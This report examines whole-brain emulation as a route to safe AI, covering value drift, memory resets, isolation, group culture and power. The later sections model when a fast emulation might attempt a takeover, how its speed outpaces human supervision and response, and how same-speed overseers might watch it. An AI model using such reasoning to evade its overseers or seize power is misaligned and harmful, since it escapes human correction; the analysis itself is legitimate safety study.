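The LessWrong post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes emulation as a route to safe AI. In 2025, one commenter on the post said his values had changed in the past ten years, so he would expect a much faster copy of himself to diverge quickly. The reply was that we usually endorse the way our values change, so the divergence isn't necessarily bad.

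The commenter guessed that about 70 per cent of people's endorsement of their own changed values is a tautology, since people naturally approve of the values they now hold. He guessed that another 20 per cent is justification of past decisions and only 10 per cent is real agreement, meaning that the earlier self, asked in advance, would have said the new values were better. He could easily imagine becoming, after hundreds of years, someone he would find horrifying and no longer regard as himself. Someone replied that this was the commenter's own failing, and that their own past self endorses their current one.

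The sceptic's side pointed out that a child of four or five would want their adult self to spend more money on sweets and toys. The other side replied that children are still maturing and that adults are much more stable. The sceptic's side agreed but said that adult preferences still change over decades, and that people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

Research suggests that people underestimate how much they will change. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the study compared different people and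 the reports of past change relied on memory. Wright and colleagues found that people also misjudge how others change. When 887 Americans rated how much 25 characteristics change over life, they put personality traits among the most stable, but in survey data those traits changed about as much as life satisfaction and self-esteem, and often more.

A volunteer for emulation would probably underestimate how much she will change in fifty years, and her sponsor might make the same mistake. Neither has any experience that would help them judge how 300 years would change her.

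The sceptic seems right that a person's approval of her present values is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, since a cult member approves of his values too. The sceptic's better test is whether the earlier self would have agreed. That is usually impossible to check because the earlier self is gone, but an emulation's operators could start her from the state they saved on the first day, show her what she came to believe after 200 years, and ask what she thinks. However, the younger woman might not understand arguments that took two centuries to develop, or the older one might have become persuasive enough to talk her into anything.

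Suppose the researcher begins by wanting biological humans to stay in charge, and slowly becomes convinced that emulations matter more because they live so much longer. Even if her younger self would find the reasoning sound, the people outside who trusted her and gave her a great deal of hardware could be in serious danger.

### Rest, short careers and resets

Time off is the remedy that delays the project least. At k = 1,000, a subjective month by a virtual sea takes 44 minutes of real time. The rest might relieve boredom and exhaustion, but it also adds a month to her subjective age, during which her values could drift further. Pausing her doesn't add to that age, but it doesn't give her any rest because she doesn't experience the pause.

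A project could instead limit how long each emulation works. If a run lasts fifty subjective years, or 18 calendar days at k = 1,000, the emulation stays within the range of human experience. She could then retire, and a fresh run from the original scan could take over with her notes. According to Hanson, slow retirement is very cheap. If cost is proportional to speed, running her at k = 0.001 costs a millionth as much per calendar hour as running her at k = 1,000. He warns that a slow retiree's life depends on the fast civilisation around her staying stable.

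Keeping careers short means losing knowledge. Bostrom's fifty thousand years of research would become a thousand careers of fifty years each. If each new run needs ten years to absorb its predecessors' notes, a fifth of the work goes into catching up, and this share grows as the notes pile up. Nobody would have more than fifty years of experience with the problem, which may not be enough if it needs a mind that has thought about it for centuries.

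Operators could go further by resetting an emulation to an exact state they saved earlier. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes, so operators would have many states to choose from. A reset undoes any memory loss, rigid habits, boredom and value drift that developed after the save. It also erases her memories of that period and everything she learned in it, though she could relearn whatever she wrote down.

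How much an emulated person loses in a reset depends partly on how much subjective time it erases. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a copy that did one short task as something they have chosen not to remember, rather than as a death. Many people would probably accept losing an afternoon this way, much as patients accept drugs that prevent them from remembering an operation. Losing forty years is different, because in that time a person may have made friends, changed her mind about religion and written the best work of her life, and the person who wakes up after the reset has done none of these things.

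Bradley and Saad allow that a person might survive the erasure of some memories. They regard deleting an emulation completely as destroying a person, which is normally a serious wrong. A reset that erases a long period lies somewhere between the two. At one stage, Emma lives about ten million subjective years in just under two calendar years, at more than five million times human speed. If OpenMind never lets her go beyond a century, it must reset her at least 100,000 times.

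Resets can also involve deception. OpenMind discovers that Emma does paperwork best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday, so it often puts her in that state. An operator could tell the emulation after each reset what had happened and how much time she had lost, but this might reduce the productivity that made the reset worthwhile.

Consent would make resets easier to defend. Before her scan, a volunteer could agree to be reset every thirty subjective years and ask the operators to keep her diaries. But when a reset is due, the emulation might object to losing those thirty years, and the agreement would bind her to a decision by someone whose wishes she may no longer share. If the operators let emulations refuse, those who have drifted furthest may be the most likely to do so.

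Resets on a fixed schedule treat all her opinions alike, but if the operators reset her whenever she says something they dislike, they are choosing her beliefs for her, even though they never touch F. Bradley and Saad call it brainwashing when OpenMind deletes Emma's emerging belief that humans should not dominate AI systems. Resetting her for her opinions would also defeat the purpose of a research project, because the operators would erase a researcher who had correctly worked out that their plan was unsafe along with one who had merely drifted.

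## Contact between fast minds and people at normal speed

Friends and colleagues help keep a living person's character stable, because they remember what she was like last year and notice when she changes. A researcher emulated at k = 1,000 could hardly hold a conversation with anyone at human speed. If she asks her brother a question and he thinks for two seconds, she waits 33 minutes. He speaks at about 150 words a minute, so his words reach her nearly seven minutes apart.

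| What the human does | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses for two seconds | 20 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Talks for an hour | 10 hours | 4.2 days | nearly 42 days |
| Sleeps for eight hours | 3.3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| Takes a day to send news | 10 days | 3.3 months | 2.7 years |

Letters would work better than live conversation for an emulation running a thousand times faster than her brother. She can write one in a subjective hour, or 3.6 seconds of his time, and do something else until he replies. But he can't keep up with what she writes. Even if he gave up his job and read her letters for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute, he would read only 120,000 words a day. She lives a thousand days in each calendar day, so he could read only 120 words about each subjective day, and he would still need time to write back.

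### Company at the same speed

Bostrom expects fast minds to interact mainly with one another rather than with "bradytelic, molasses-like humans" (*Superintelligence*, chapter 3, p. 53). Biologists use "bradytelic" to describe species that evolve unusually slowly. He adds that very fast minds who work together may have to live on computers in the same building, because they would wait too long for signals between distant machines.

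At k = 1,000 they could be farther apart than that. Hanson estimates that people at this speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality if their computers are within 15 kilometres of each other, because he wants the signal delay to be shorter than a person's reaction time. The figure is right for a reaction time of a tenth of a second. At k = 1,000 that is a ten-thousandth of a calendar second, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. Light is slower in optical fibre, so the practical distance is nearer ten kilometres, which would still let a team spread across a city.

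The engineer Keith Henson calculated a similar limit for minds running a million times faster than ours. In an article that Hanson's *Henson On Ems* quotes and criticises, he allowed two subjective seconds between a remark and the start of the reply, which requires everyone in a community to be within 300 metres of each other. Henson imagined spheres of this size deep in the ocean for cooling, each holding nearly 30 million people, and expected humanity to split into separate cultures. He compared this to the Roman Empire, which he thought fell apart partly because its communications failed.

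Hanson replied that societies have held together even when messages took weeks, and that we still have many cultures now, when we can talk to almost anyone without delay. This is a good reply, and the problem hardly arises among fast people at k = 1,000. A signal can travel through fibre to the far side of the Earth and back in about a fifth of a second, which would feel to them like a little over three minutes.

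Hanson's point also gives some hope for contact with humans. If our researcher is willing to wait three weeks for a reply, as people once did when letters went by sea, her brother has 30 minutes to write one, which he could manage now and then. But she would hear nothing for 11 months each time he slept through the night.

Hanson also expects faster emulations to have higher status. In his emulation economy, they settle at a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below. Faster emulations tend to be the bosses and to host the meetings. They hear news first and have more money, since speed costs money. Humans, who are slow and can't compete for most jobs, have low status. Hanson suggests that visiting another "speed culture" would be an exotic kind of travel.

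With a speed ratio of eight, neighbouring classes could just about talk, since a two-second pause by the slower speaker would last 16 seconds for the faster one. Across three such steps, it would last about 17 minutes. All this is a forecast for a large society in which emulations compete for wages, so it is little guide to a single research project. But a project might create a small version of this hierarchy if it ran its managers faster than its other staff.

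Early on, the need to work with humans might hold speeds down. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson argued that the first uploads would work mostly with ordinary people and have to learn their jobs from them, so great speed might not be worth the cost of the hardware. Once uploads made up more of the economy, whole communities of them could standardise on a faster speed, which would make speed worth paying for but leave humans out of the conversation.

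### The price of slowing down

An emulation who wants to see her family can ask the operator to slow her to k = 1 for the visit. Sandberg argues that emulated people should have something like a right to this. His paper, quoted in Hanson's *Random Rights Are Bad*, says that a very fast emulation would be cut off from biological humans "by their glacial slowness". Since human rights mostly concern dealings with other people and institutions, he concluded that an emulated person needs to be able to interact in real time. Hanson disagreed, and compared such rights to a right to a kitchen stocked with certain random spices.

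Slowing down costs nothing in hardware, but it costs a great deal of speed. Suppose she spends a share s of her subjective life with humans at k = 1 and the rest at speed k. One subjective year then takes s calendar years of company and (1 − s)/k calendar years of everything else, so that

effective speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k), which for k above 1 is always less than 1/s.

This bound is this report's own calculation, not Bostrom's or Hanson's. It uses Amdahl's law again, with time spent with people at normal speed replacing time spent waiting. The table gives the bound for different amounts of contact, measured in subjective time.

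| Time with humans | Effective speed-up at k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 | Limit (1/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of her life | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| An hour a day | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| An hour a week | 144 | 168 | 168 |
| An hour a month | 422 | 729 | 730 |

Spending a tenth of her life with other people at normal speed, or about 17 hours a week, would not be unusual. But it would cut a thousandfold speed-up to less than tenfold, and no better computer could raise it above ten. If she instead ran at twice normal speed (k = 2) during visits and accepted hearing everyone talk at half speed, the limit would double to twenty.

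Suppose an emulated mother slows to normal speed for an hour every calendar evening. Her family sees her every day, and the project loses only about 4 per cent of its speed, but she lives through 2.6 years between visits. A sponsor could call this arrangement generous without noticing how long she goes without seeing her children.

### The forager-band reply

The easier solution is to give a fast emulation companions who run at her speed. Alex Mennen proposed this in 2016, in the comments on his LessWrong post about reaching superintelligence through emulation, after a commenter wondered how unusually long subjective time and relative isolation would affect the mental health of uploaded people. Mennen doubted that it would be a problem. He wrote that foragers lived in small bands, and that if hardware is not the bottleneck for the first emulation, a project that can run one person can soon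 run a small group.

The commenter then asked about the opposite case, in which hardware is scarce and one organisation controls it. That organisation might have to choose between uploading a single person, whatever the psychological effects, and delaying the use of a technology it already has. The lone emulation could slow down to talk to biological humans, but if she did this too often she would lose the extra subjective time.

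Mennen answered that no one would have to make this choice because of hardware limits. If the computing power needed is proportional to speed, hardware that can run one person at k = 1,000 can run ten at k = 100. If the hardware has only enough power to run one person at about human speed, that person can talk to ordinary people.

This seems right about processors, but companions also require brain scans. The first successful project may have only one usable scan, so the other nine members of the band would be copies of the same woman. At first they would all have the same memories and blind spots, so none of them could tell the others a story they hadn't heard. Nobody knows whether that would feel like company. The organisation may also prefer one very fast researcher to ten slower ones, in which case it would be choosing to leave her alone for the sake of speed.

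The comparison with foragers also has a weakness, because a band of a few dozen people was rarely isolated. Its members visited neighbouring bands, married into them and moved between them, and children kept being born. Forager life suggests that a few dozen people are enough for everyday company, but it doesn't show how the same few dozen adults would get on after eighty years in a closed group.

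### What isolated people have gone through

Hanson thought in 1994 that an upload without some connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. The nearest human evidence comes from prisoners in solitary confinement. *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (Kaba, Lewis and colleagues, 2014) examined 244,699 admissions to New York City's jails. The 7.3 per cent of admissions that included time in solitary accounted for 53.3 per cent of the acts of self-harm. After adjustment for mental illness, age, race and length of stay, prisoners who had been in solitary were still about 6.9 times as likely to harm themselves. Some may have done it to get out of solitary, in which case the figure would be a better measure of how much they hated it than of madness.

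Other prison research is less alarming. In *A Longitudinal Study of Administrative Segregation* (2013), O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues tested 247 men in Colorado prisons repeatedly over a year. On average, those in segregation did not deteriorate more than comparable prisoners elsewhere. Critics have disputed the methods, and the study covers only one year.

An emulated volunteer would be better off than these prisoners in most ways. She would have a comfortable virtual house, a library and work she believed in, and nobody would be punishing her. But a prisoner in solitary usually hears a guard's voice every day, while a lone emulation at k = 1,000 might wait months of her own time to hear one sentence, and her isolation could last for centuries. The prison studies are therefore a good reason to avoid running an emulation alone, though we can't predict from them how badly it would go.

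The record is much better for small groups. *Incidence of Psychiatric Disorders after Extended Residence in Antarctica* (Palinkas, Glogower and colleagues, 2004) found that about 5 per cent of 313 men and women who had spent a winter at two American stations developed a psychiatric disorder. An earlier study by Palinkas compared 327 Navy men who had wintered in Antarctica with 2,396 who had qualified to go but served elsewhere. The men who had wintered there went into hospital less often in later years. They may have learned to cope during the winter, or the men the Navy sent may have been a little tougher to begin with.

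The Mars-500 experiment sealed six men in a set of chambers in Moscow for 520 days in 2010 and 2011. They filled in weekly questionnaires, which Basner, Dinges and colleagues analysed in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* (2014). One man reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks. The two who felt most stressed and exhausted accounted for 85 per cent of the conflicts the crew reported, while another two showed no distress. Six people are too few to generalise from these percentages, but the results show how differently carefully screened men can react to the same confinement.

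NASA's CHAPEA programme has twice shut a crew of four volunteers in a 3D-printed habitat in Houston for 378 days to rehearse a stay on Mars. The first crew came out in July 2024 (NASA, 2024) and the second on 31 October 2026. According to NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (2026), messages to the second crew took up to 22 minutes each way, and nobody could phone home. For two weeks the crew had no outside contact, to imitate the sun blocking the signal between Earth and Mars. The flight engineer, James Spicer, told Texas Public Radio that he received more than 4,000 emails during the mission (*They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston*, 2026).

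The crew seem to have come through it well. In Interaksyon's *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026), Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, joked about "living in captivity of our own free will". She also told NASA that on most days she did not feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on. Spicer was surprised by how little he missed constant news. These are public remarks by volunteers proud of their mission, and the researchers still had two weeks of tests and interviews ahead. But the remarks support Mennen's view that a few good companions can do a lot to offset isolation.

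The crew had far more contact with home than a fast emulation could expect. At k = 1,000, their longest round-trip delay of 44 minutes would last 2.6 calendar seconds, and the emulation's friends would have to read her message and answer it in that time. To match the emails Spicer received, they would have to send her one every eight seconds for nine hours. The two-week blackout would last 20 calendar minutes, so she would go through one whenever all her friends were away for that long, such as at lunch.

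The crews in Moscow, Houston and Antarctica also knew roughly when they would go home. An emulated researcher might have no such date, or one fifty subjective years away. If two people in her group come to hate each other, neither can count on leaving soon. The operators could move one of them to another group or pause one for a while, which no expedition leader can do, but somebody would first have to notice the quarrel, and at k = 1,000 a subjective year of feuding takes less than nine hours of outside time.

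### How a group could drift

Companions might keep every member of the group sane and friendly while the group's values drifted away from those of people outside. Each member would compare herself with the others, so if they all changed together, none of them would notice. Value drift is a problem even for someone who lives alone, but people in a group can also pull one another in a new direction and then treat it as normal.

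Harrington, Gubian and colleagues (2019) measured a very small case of this in *Phonetic Change in an Antarctic Winter*. They recorded eleven people before the group left for a British research station and several times during the stay. The winterers came with different accents, but over the winter their pronunciation began to converge, and they started to say the vowel in "flow" a little further forward in the mouth. The researchers had built a computer model in which each speaker's pronunciation shifts slightly towards what she hears, and it predicted some of the changes.

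The shifts were tiny, and eleven people is a small sample. But the shifts took only months, and nobody was trying to create an accent. At k = 1,000, six months of subjective time pass in less than four and a half hours. In one calendar year, a group would have a thousand years for such changes to add up, about the time since people spoke Old English.

An emulated group's speech would change less than that. Children cause much of the change in a language, and the group would have no children. Its members would also have recordings and a library to remind them how people outside speak. Adults' speech does change, however. Harrington and two other colleagues had earlier compared Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts from the 1950s with those from the 1980s, and found that her vowels had moved part of the way towards those of her less aristocratic subjects, even though she was among the least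 likely people in Britain to copy her neighbours' accents.

An accent is harmless, but the project's sponsor would care much more about norms and loyalty, where the evidence is weaker. The Mars-500 crew reported about five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another. That could be an early sign of a group uniting against outsiders, but mission control also gave the orders, and people who share a sealed chamber have good reason to direct their irritation at someone outside it. Hanson predicts that teams of copies would quickly develop their own cultures, which seems likely enough given how fast offices and school classes do.

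The economist Bryan Caplan takes the idea much further in a review of Hanson's book for Econlib (2016). He argues that if emulations are psychologically like humans, they would develop a radically separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations, which could lead to violent and even genocidal conflict with biological humans. He adds that their speed multiplies the danger. At k = 1,000, a 25-year human generation contains a thousand emulated ones. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict in those 25 years would be 63 per cent.

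Caplan's only evidence for a separate identity is the general history of human groups, and the calculation depends on a risk that nobody can estimate. He also doesn't expect the conflict, because he thinks people would choose to emulate the most docile and robot-like workers. However, his argument about exposure applies to gradual drift as well as war. Even if a research group is unlikely to turn away from outsiders in any one generation, its sponsor has to consider the risk over all the generations that fit into the project.

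One remedy would be to keep adding people from outside. At k = 1,000, adding one newcomer every subjective decade would require a new scan about every three and a half days. Each newcomer might not help much, because she would be one person among thirty who had known each other for a century, and the winterers' accents suggest that she would adapt to the group. Regular visits at human speed would expose the whole group to outsiders at once, subject to the 1/s limit.

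### Caring about people who hardly move

When the researcher looks at her brother through a live camera, he hardly seems to move. A smile he forms in half a second takes eight minutes for her. She knows he is thinking and feeling as usual, but she may find it hard to keep this in mind for years.

Psychologists have some evidence that speed affects how much of a mind we see in others. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007), Morewedge, Preston and Wegner showed participants humans, animals, robots and animated figures moving at different speeds. Participants attributed more thought and intention to those that moved at about the natural human pace than to faster or slower ones. The slow figures were nowhere near a thousand times too slow, as people would appear to an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human, and the participants weren't watching family members. We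 therefore don't know how strong the bias would be in an emulation that remembers being human.

Slow motion can also make people look worse than they are. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) showed people footage of a real murder and of violent tackles in American football. Those who watched in slow motion judged the act more deliberate, partly because the person seemed to have had more time to think. This happened even when viewers knew how much time had really passed. An emulation who watches a frightened official take what feels like half an hour to reach for the off switch might similarly mistake a reflex for malice.

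Instead of watching the official live, she could have her computer record him and play the scene back a thousand times faster, so that he moved and spoke at a normal pace. In the experiments, seeing the footage at both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it. She would also have to wait for the recording. A one-minute message from her brother would take almost 17 subjective hours to arrive, though he would look and sound normal when she played it.

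Whether she would keep caring about humans in general is mostly conjecture. Hanson expects emulations to feel gratitude towards humans but not respect, and compares humans in that world to today's retired people, whom we rarely kill or rob. One of his reasons is that we have many direct social ties to retired people, but a difference of speed would weaken such ties. His other reason is that robbing them would threaten the laws and markets everyone relies on. This reason could hold without any affection, but only as long as fast people still needed the same laws and markets as humans.

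However, people often stay devoted to someone who can't respond. Some sit for years beside a relative in a coma, and some write for decades to a husband or wife in prison. The emulated researcher would have one advantage over them, because the people she left behind would barely change. If she was scanned when her daughter was ten and then worked for fifty subjective years at k = 1,000, only 18 days would pass for her daughter, who would still want her mother back. But the researcher would have fifty years of other memories, and might need the old recordings to remember how to talk to her daughter.

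## Power and conduct at a thousand times human speed

An emulated researcher could stay sane, keep her values and still love her daughter, yet do something at k = 1,000 that she would never have done before her scan, because she would have choices that nobody has had before. Bostrom raises this worry in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (pp. 242–243). A project would presumably try to emulate people of exceptional virtue, but he thinks it may be hard to predict how such a person will act in radically alien circumstances, with superhuman intelligence, and "tempted with an opportunity for world domination". Speed alone wouldn't improve the quality of the researcher's thinking, but it would make her circumstances alien and might give her that opportunity.

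### The same motives with new options

Most people never try to seize power, and one reason is that they would fail. Suppose a person would gain G from a successful takeover, lose L if it failed, and suffer a cost c in guilt either way. If her chance of success is q, she has reason to try when

q × G − (1 − q) × L > c, or equivalently q > (L + c) ÷ (G + L).

For two hypothetical colleagues, Anna and Beth, G and L are both 50, in units of how much they care. Anna's guilt, c, would be 10, so she would try if her chance of success were above 60 per cent. Beth's would be 60, so she wouldn't try even if she were certain to win. At the odds ordinary people face, neither tries, so after forty years they have the same blameless record. Speeding them up raises q but doesn't change G, L or c. Anna may then try, which would surprise everybody, including herself, even though her motives haven't changed.

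The gain, G, can include benefits to others. A kind person who believes she could end a war may have a larger G than a greedy person, and if she thinks she has a duty to act, she may feel guiltier about holding back.

### Where the advantage comes from

A fast mind can plan between an opponent's moves. If a human negotiator hesitates for one minute, an emulation at k = 1,000 has almost 17 hours, enough to reread his letters, draft answers to what he might say next, and get a night's sleep. Forty such pauses would give her almost four weeks to prepare. The extra time helps most when she already has the facts and needs to work out what follows from them, but she still wouldn't know what he had decided to keep to himself.

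She could also turn a short lead into a long one, as Bostrom's safety project does with its fifty thousand years. At k = 1,000, a lead of three months gives her 250 subjective years, and if she spends some of them designing better hardware, the lead may grow. But it would be fragile, because everything she had learned would be stored in a file, and a rival who stole a copy would gain 250 years of learning at once.

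Finally, an emulation could finish acting before anyone responded. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders. The staff were at their desks and badly wanted to stop it, but took about 45 minutes to do so, and the firm lost more than $400 million. At k = 1,000, 45 minutes would give an emulation about a month to notice the alarm and change her plans, which faulty software cannot do.

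Routine supervision has the same weakness, because she would go longer between checks than a sensible employer would allow a new member of staff. A daily review would come every 2.7 years of her time, and a weekly board meeting every 19 years.

### What thinking can't hurry

The bottleneck formula for research also applies to an emulation attempting a takeover, because factories, experiments and robot bodies would not speed up with her. At a thousand times human speed, she would experience the three years it takes to build a factory as 3,000 years. If she relied on people to act for her, they would still sleep, hesitate and talk to their friends.

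The emulation also depends on hardware and electricity that somebody else owns. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, so an emulation that needed a machine like it couldn't hide in a basement. The owner of the building can cut the power, however much time her speed gives her to see it coming.

These limits are weaker if she can take over things that already exist, as officers who lead a coup use an army that somebody else raised. The more an army, power grid or port is already run by computers, the less she would have to build or wait for. The physical world would therefore protect a society of hand-operated machinery well against a fast emulation, but a society able to emulate a human brain would probably have automated a great deal.

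### Hanson and Shulman on the first mover's lead

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints an argument from November 2008 about whether the first group to build emulations could take over the world. In the opening essay, "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson expected dozens of groups to enter the race once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to cut costs through thousands of small improvements, satisfy regulators and find customers, while news of its methods leaked. Its owners might make trillions, and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson thought self-interest would discourage them from wanton destruction.

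Carl Shulman replied the same day with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". He thought the balance would tip when running an emulated engineer became cheaper than hiring a human one. Until then, a project can grow only as fast as it finds experts. Afterwards it can run as many as its hardware allows, and those engineers can work on making emulations cheaper. If R is the stock of research so far, in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run, then

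growth of R per year = h × e,

and e rises as R grows.

The outcome depends heavily on how e rises with R. Suppose a project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years, and e doubles whenever R doubles. With hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers, both double about every seven years. With hardware for a million, they double every two and a half days. But if e grows only with the square root of R, the same million researchers improve it about fiftyfold in their first year, which would be a huge gain but not an explosion. Nobody knows which relation is closer to the truth, and neither case includes time spent waiting for experiments. Some of the savings would come from simplifying the brain model, so later researchers might no longer be unaltered emulations.

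Shulman expected a government to supply the hardware, because he thought no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. A firm that escaped nationalisation could earn money by selling its emulations' music, books and games online, or make a private deal with a few owners of large server farms.

| Question | Hanson | Shulman |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the lead? | Not much more than a year | A few months of sole know-how could be enough |
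| Can the leader keep its methods secret? | Only partly, because information leaks | Yes, for months, if its staff support its aims |
| What limits further progress? | Many small improvements, suppliers, customers and regulators | Computing hardware |
| Would emulations stay loyal to a project? | Probably not, since even twins fight and ideologues split | Yes, if the project chooses them well, tests them and restores saved states |
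| What protects everyone else? | Trade and self-interest | Treaties with inspection, or the leader's good motives |

Hanson objected that a firm with a profitable product has wealth, but anyone else with wealth can invest in research too. The economist James Miller added that a competitor expecting later profits could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that this works only if lenders trust the courts to enforce their contracts, which they might not during such a change. Hanson also thought that people who plan for total war are likely to get one, and told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". Shulman said he wasn't calling peace impossible, but argued that states trade and tax less when human labour is worth less than it costs to keep a human alive, which would weaken the usual selfish reasons for treating outsiders decently.

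Hanson and Shulman give similar estimates of the calendar lead but disagree about what a project could do with it, which depends heavily on the speed factor k during the lead. At k = 1,000, even Hanson's single year gives a project a thousand subjective years. But Miller suggested that the first emulation might need billions of dollars' worth of hardware and still take ten seconds to think what a human thinks in one. At that speed, k = 0.1, a year's lead gives about five subjective weeks. Hanson's crowded market therefore looks more likely if computing power is the last obstacle to emulation, while Shulman's scenario is much easier to believe if the last obstacle is neuroscience.

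In a second essay, Shulman described a problem for Hanson's market. In his example, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice rent space on Google's servers. A new programming language makes their skills obsolete, so they can't pay the rent and face deletion. If the Alices resist, the humans who own the servers may lose their property. If they submit peacefully, a project could build an equally obedient population and use it to seize power. Hanson replied that farming would have seemed repugnant and unworkable to hunters, as industry would have to farmers, yet the groups that adopted them won. That is a fair reply to the claim that such an economy could never arise, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma.

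Shulman mostly feared what the owners of loyal emulations would do, a danger that the temptation argument can hide. He thought social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run the same kind of project as a dictator, because they would fear what would happen if someone else got there first. Making an emulation more obedient reduces the danger from her but increases the danger from whoever gives her orders.

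### Does power change people or reveal them?

Anna's guilt stayed fixed while her chances improved, so power only revealed what she was already willing to do. Power might also lower the guilt itself, c, until even Beth became willing. Psychologists have looked for both effects.

In 2003 Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act with less inhibition, while people without power pay more attention to threats. They based this theory on earlier research and did not run a new experiment. The 2013 review *Interpersonal Power* cites their paper for the view that power frees people to express themselves. If so, the effect of power on people's behavior depends on what they are like.

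Much of the evidence on power comes from people who only imagined having it or remembered a time when they did. Some results from this method have not replicated. In a well-known experiment, remembering power seemed to make people worse at taking another person's point of view, but Many Labs 3, a replication project at 20 universities, repeated the experiment in 2016 and found no such effect. Claims about body posture have also failed to replicate. The review *On power and its corrupting effects* reports that people who adopt powerful poses have more testosterone and less of the stress hormone cortisol, but Eva Ranehill and colleagues found neither change when they tested 200 people in 2015.

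Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), avoided this problem by giving people real power over real money. They appointed the leaders, so people who crave power couldn't select themselves for the job. Each leader decided how much the group's members would earn, and could take extra at the followers' expense. For every 5 units the leader gained this way, the followers lost 6. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more corrupt if they had more followers or more options to choose from.

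The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Participants had first said what a responsible leader should do, so the leaders knew when they were breaking a norm their peers had endorsed. Those who scored higher on a personality measure of honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and whose testosterone was high before the game.

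A strong moral identity, meaning that being a good person is central to how someone sees herself, seems to offer more protection. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues report a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). Feeling powerful was linked to more selfish behavior among people with a weak moral identity and to less among people with a strong one, apparently because the latter group became more aware of the moral side of a decision. The agreement between the survey and the experiment is encouraging, but the same team carried out both.

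The results on honesty and moral identity do not strictly contradict each other. The two traits are different, and DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave participants actual power. Even so, the Bendahan result is discouraging for a project that picked someone for her honesty.

Later work partly supports that experiment without repeating it exactly. *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) again varied how many followers leaders had and how many ways they could divide the money. Leaders with three followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way than leaders with one, and leaders with more options were able to act more selfishly. Mead (2018) tested whether power corrupts people because it makes them more narcissistic, especially more entitled. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*,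 the researchers told all 206 participants that they had the best leadership score, but told only half that they would be the boss. Entitlement rose among the bosses with high testosterone.

These experiments suggest that power gives people more options to do what they were already willing to do, and that having power over others also changes how some of them think. A fast emulation would have the extra options as soon as she was switched on. Changes in her thinking would take longer by her own clock, but a subjective year lasts less than nine hours outside.

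This evidence doesn't easily apply to emulations. The leaders had power over a few strangers for a short time and played for modest sums, and most of what they did would have been legal. An emulation might control far more, but she would also know that someone could pause or delete her without asking. She might feel helpless despite having great power over the outside world, and nobody knows which would affect her behavior more. A faithful emulation would also have a simulated testosterone level, and an operator who lowered it to make her safer would be redesigning her.

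### Choosing whom to emulate

Beth would be the better person to emulate, but she is hard to tell from Anna because their records look the same when the chance of getting away with abusing power is ordinary. The most informative candidates would be people who once held a lot of power with little supervision and gave it up when they could have kept it. Even they probably had less chance of getting away with abuse than a fast emulation would.

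Mineault and colleagues doubt that choosing an exemplary person to emulate would settle the matter. Even a copy of Gandhi would raise hard questions about identity and values, and they point out that identical twins with different experiences can lead very different lives. A copy of Gandhi that could out-think every government within hours would have experiences the original never had.

Operators could learn more by testing the emulation. They might run her at human speed in a virtual world where a takeover seemed possible, to see how she behaves when she thinks she can win, which job references can't show. But a clever person would suspect a test and might behave well for that reason. Deceiving her would also be a poor way to begin a relationship that depends on trust. A test of a few months would also miss any change that only decades of power would cause.

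### Overseers at the same speed

Humans can't keep watch over an emulation who lives through five weeks during their lunch break, but other emulations can. A colleague also running at k = 1,000 could read her work every subjective evening and ask about anything odd while she still remembered it. Some evidence suggests that being watched affects behavior. In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, participants watched film clips about power and then divided money between themselves and a girl in need. The effect of the clips on their generosity depended on whether the experimenter was watching.

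Several overseers help only if they are different people. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of going along with a dangerous plan. If three overseers decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is one in a thousand. If they are three copies of the same woman, it could be close to one in ten. Different people may also stop judging independently after a century together, because the members of a closed group can come to share the same views.

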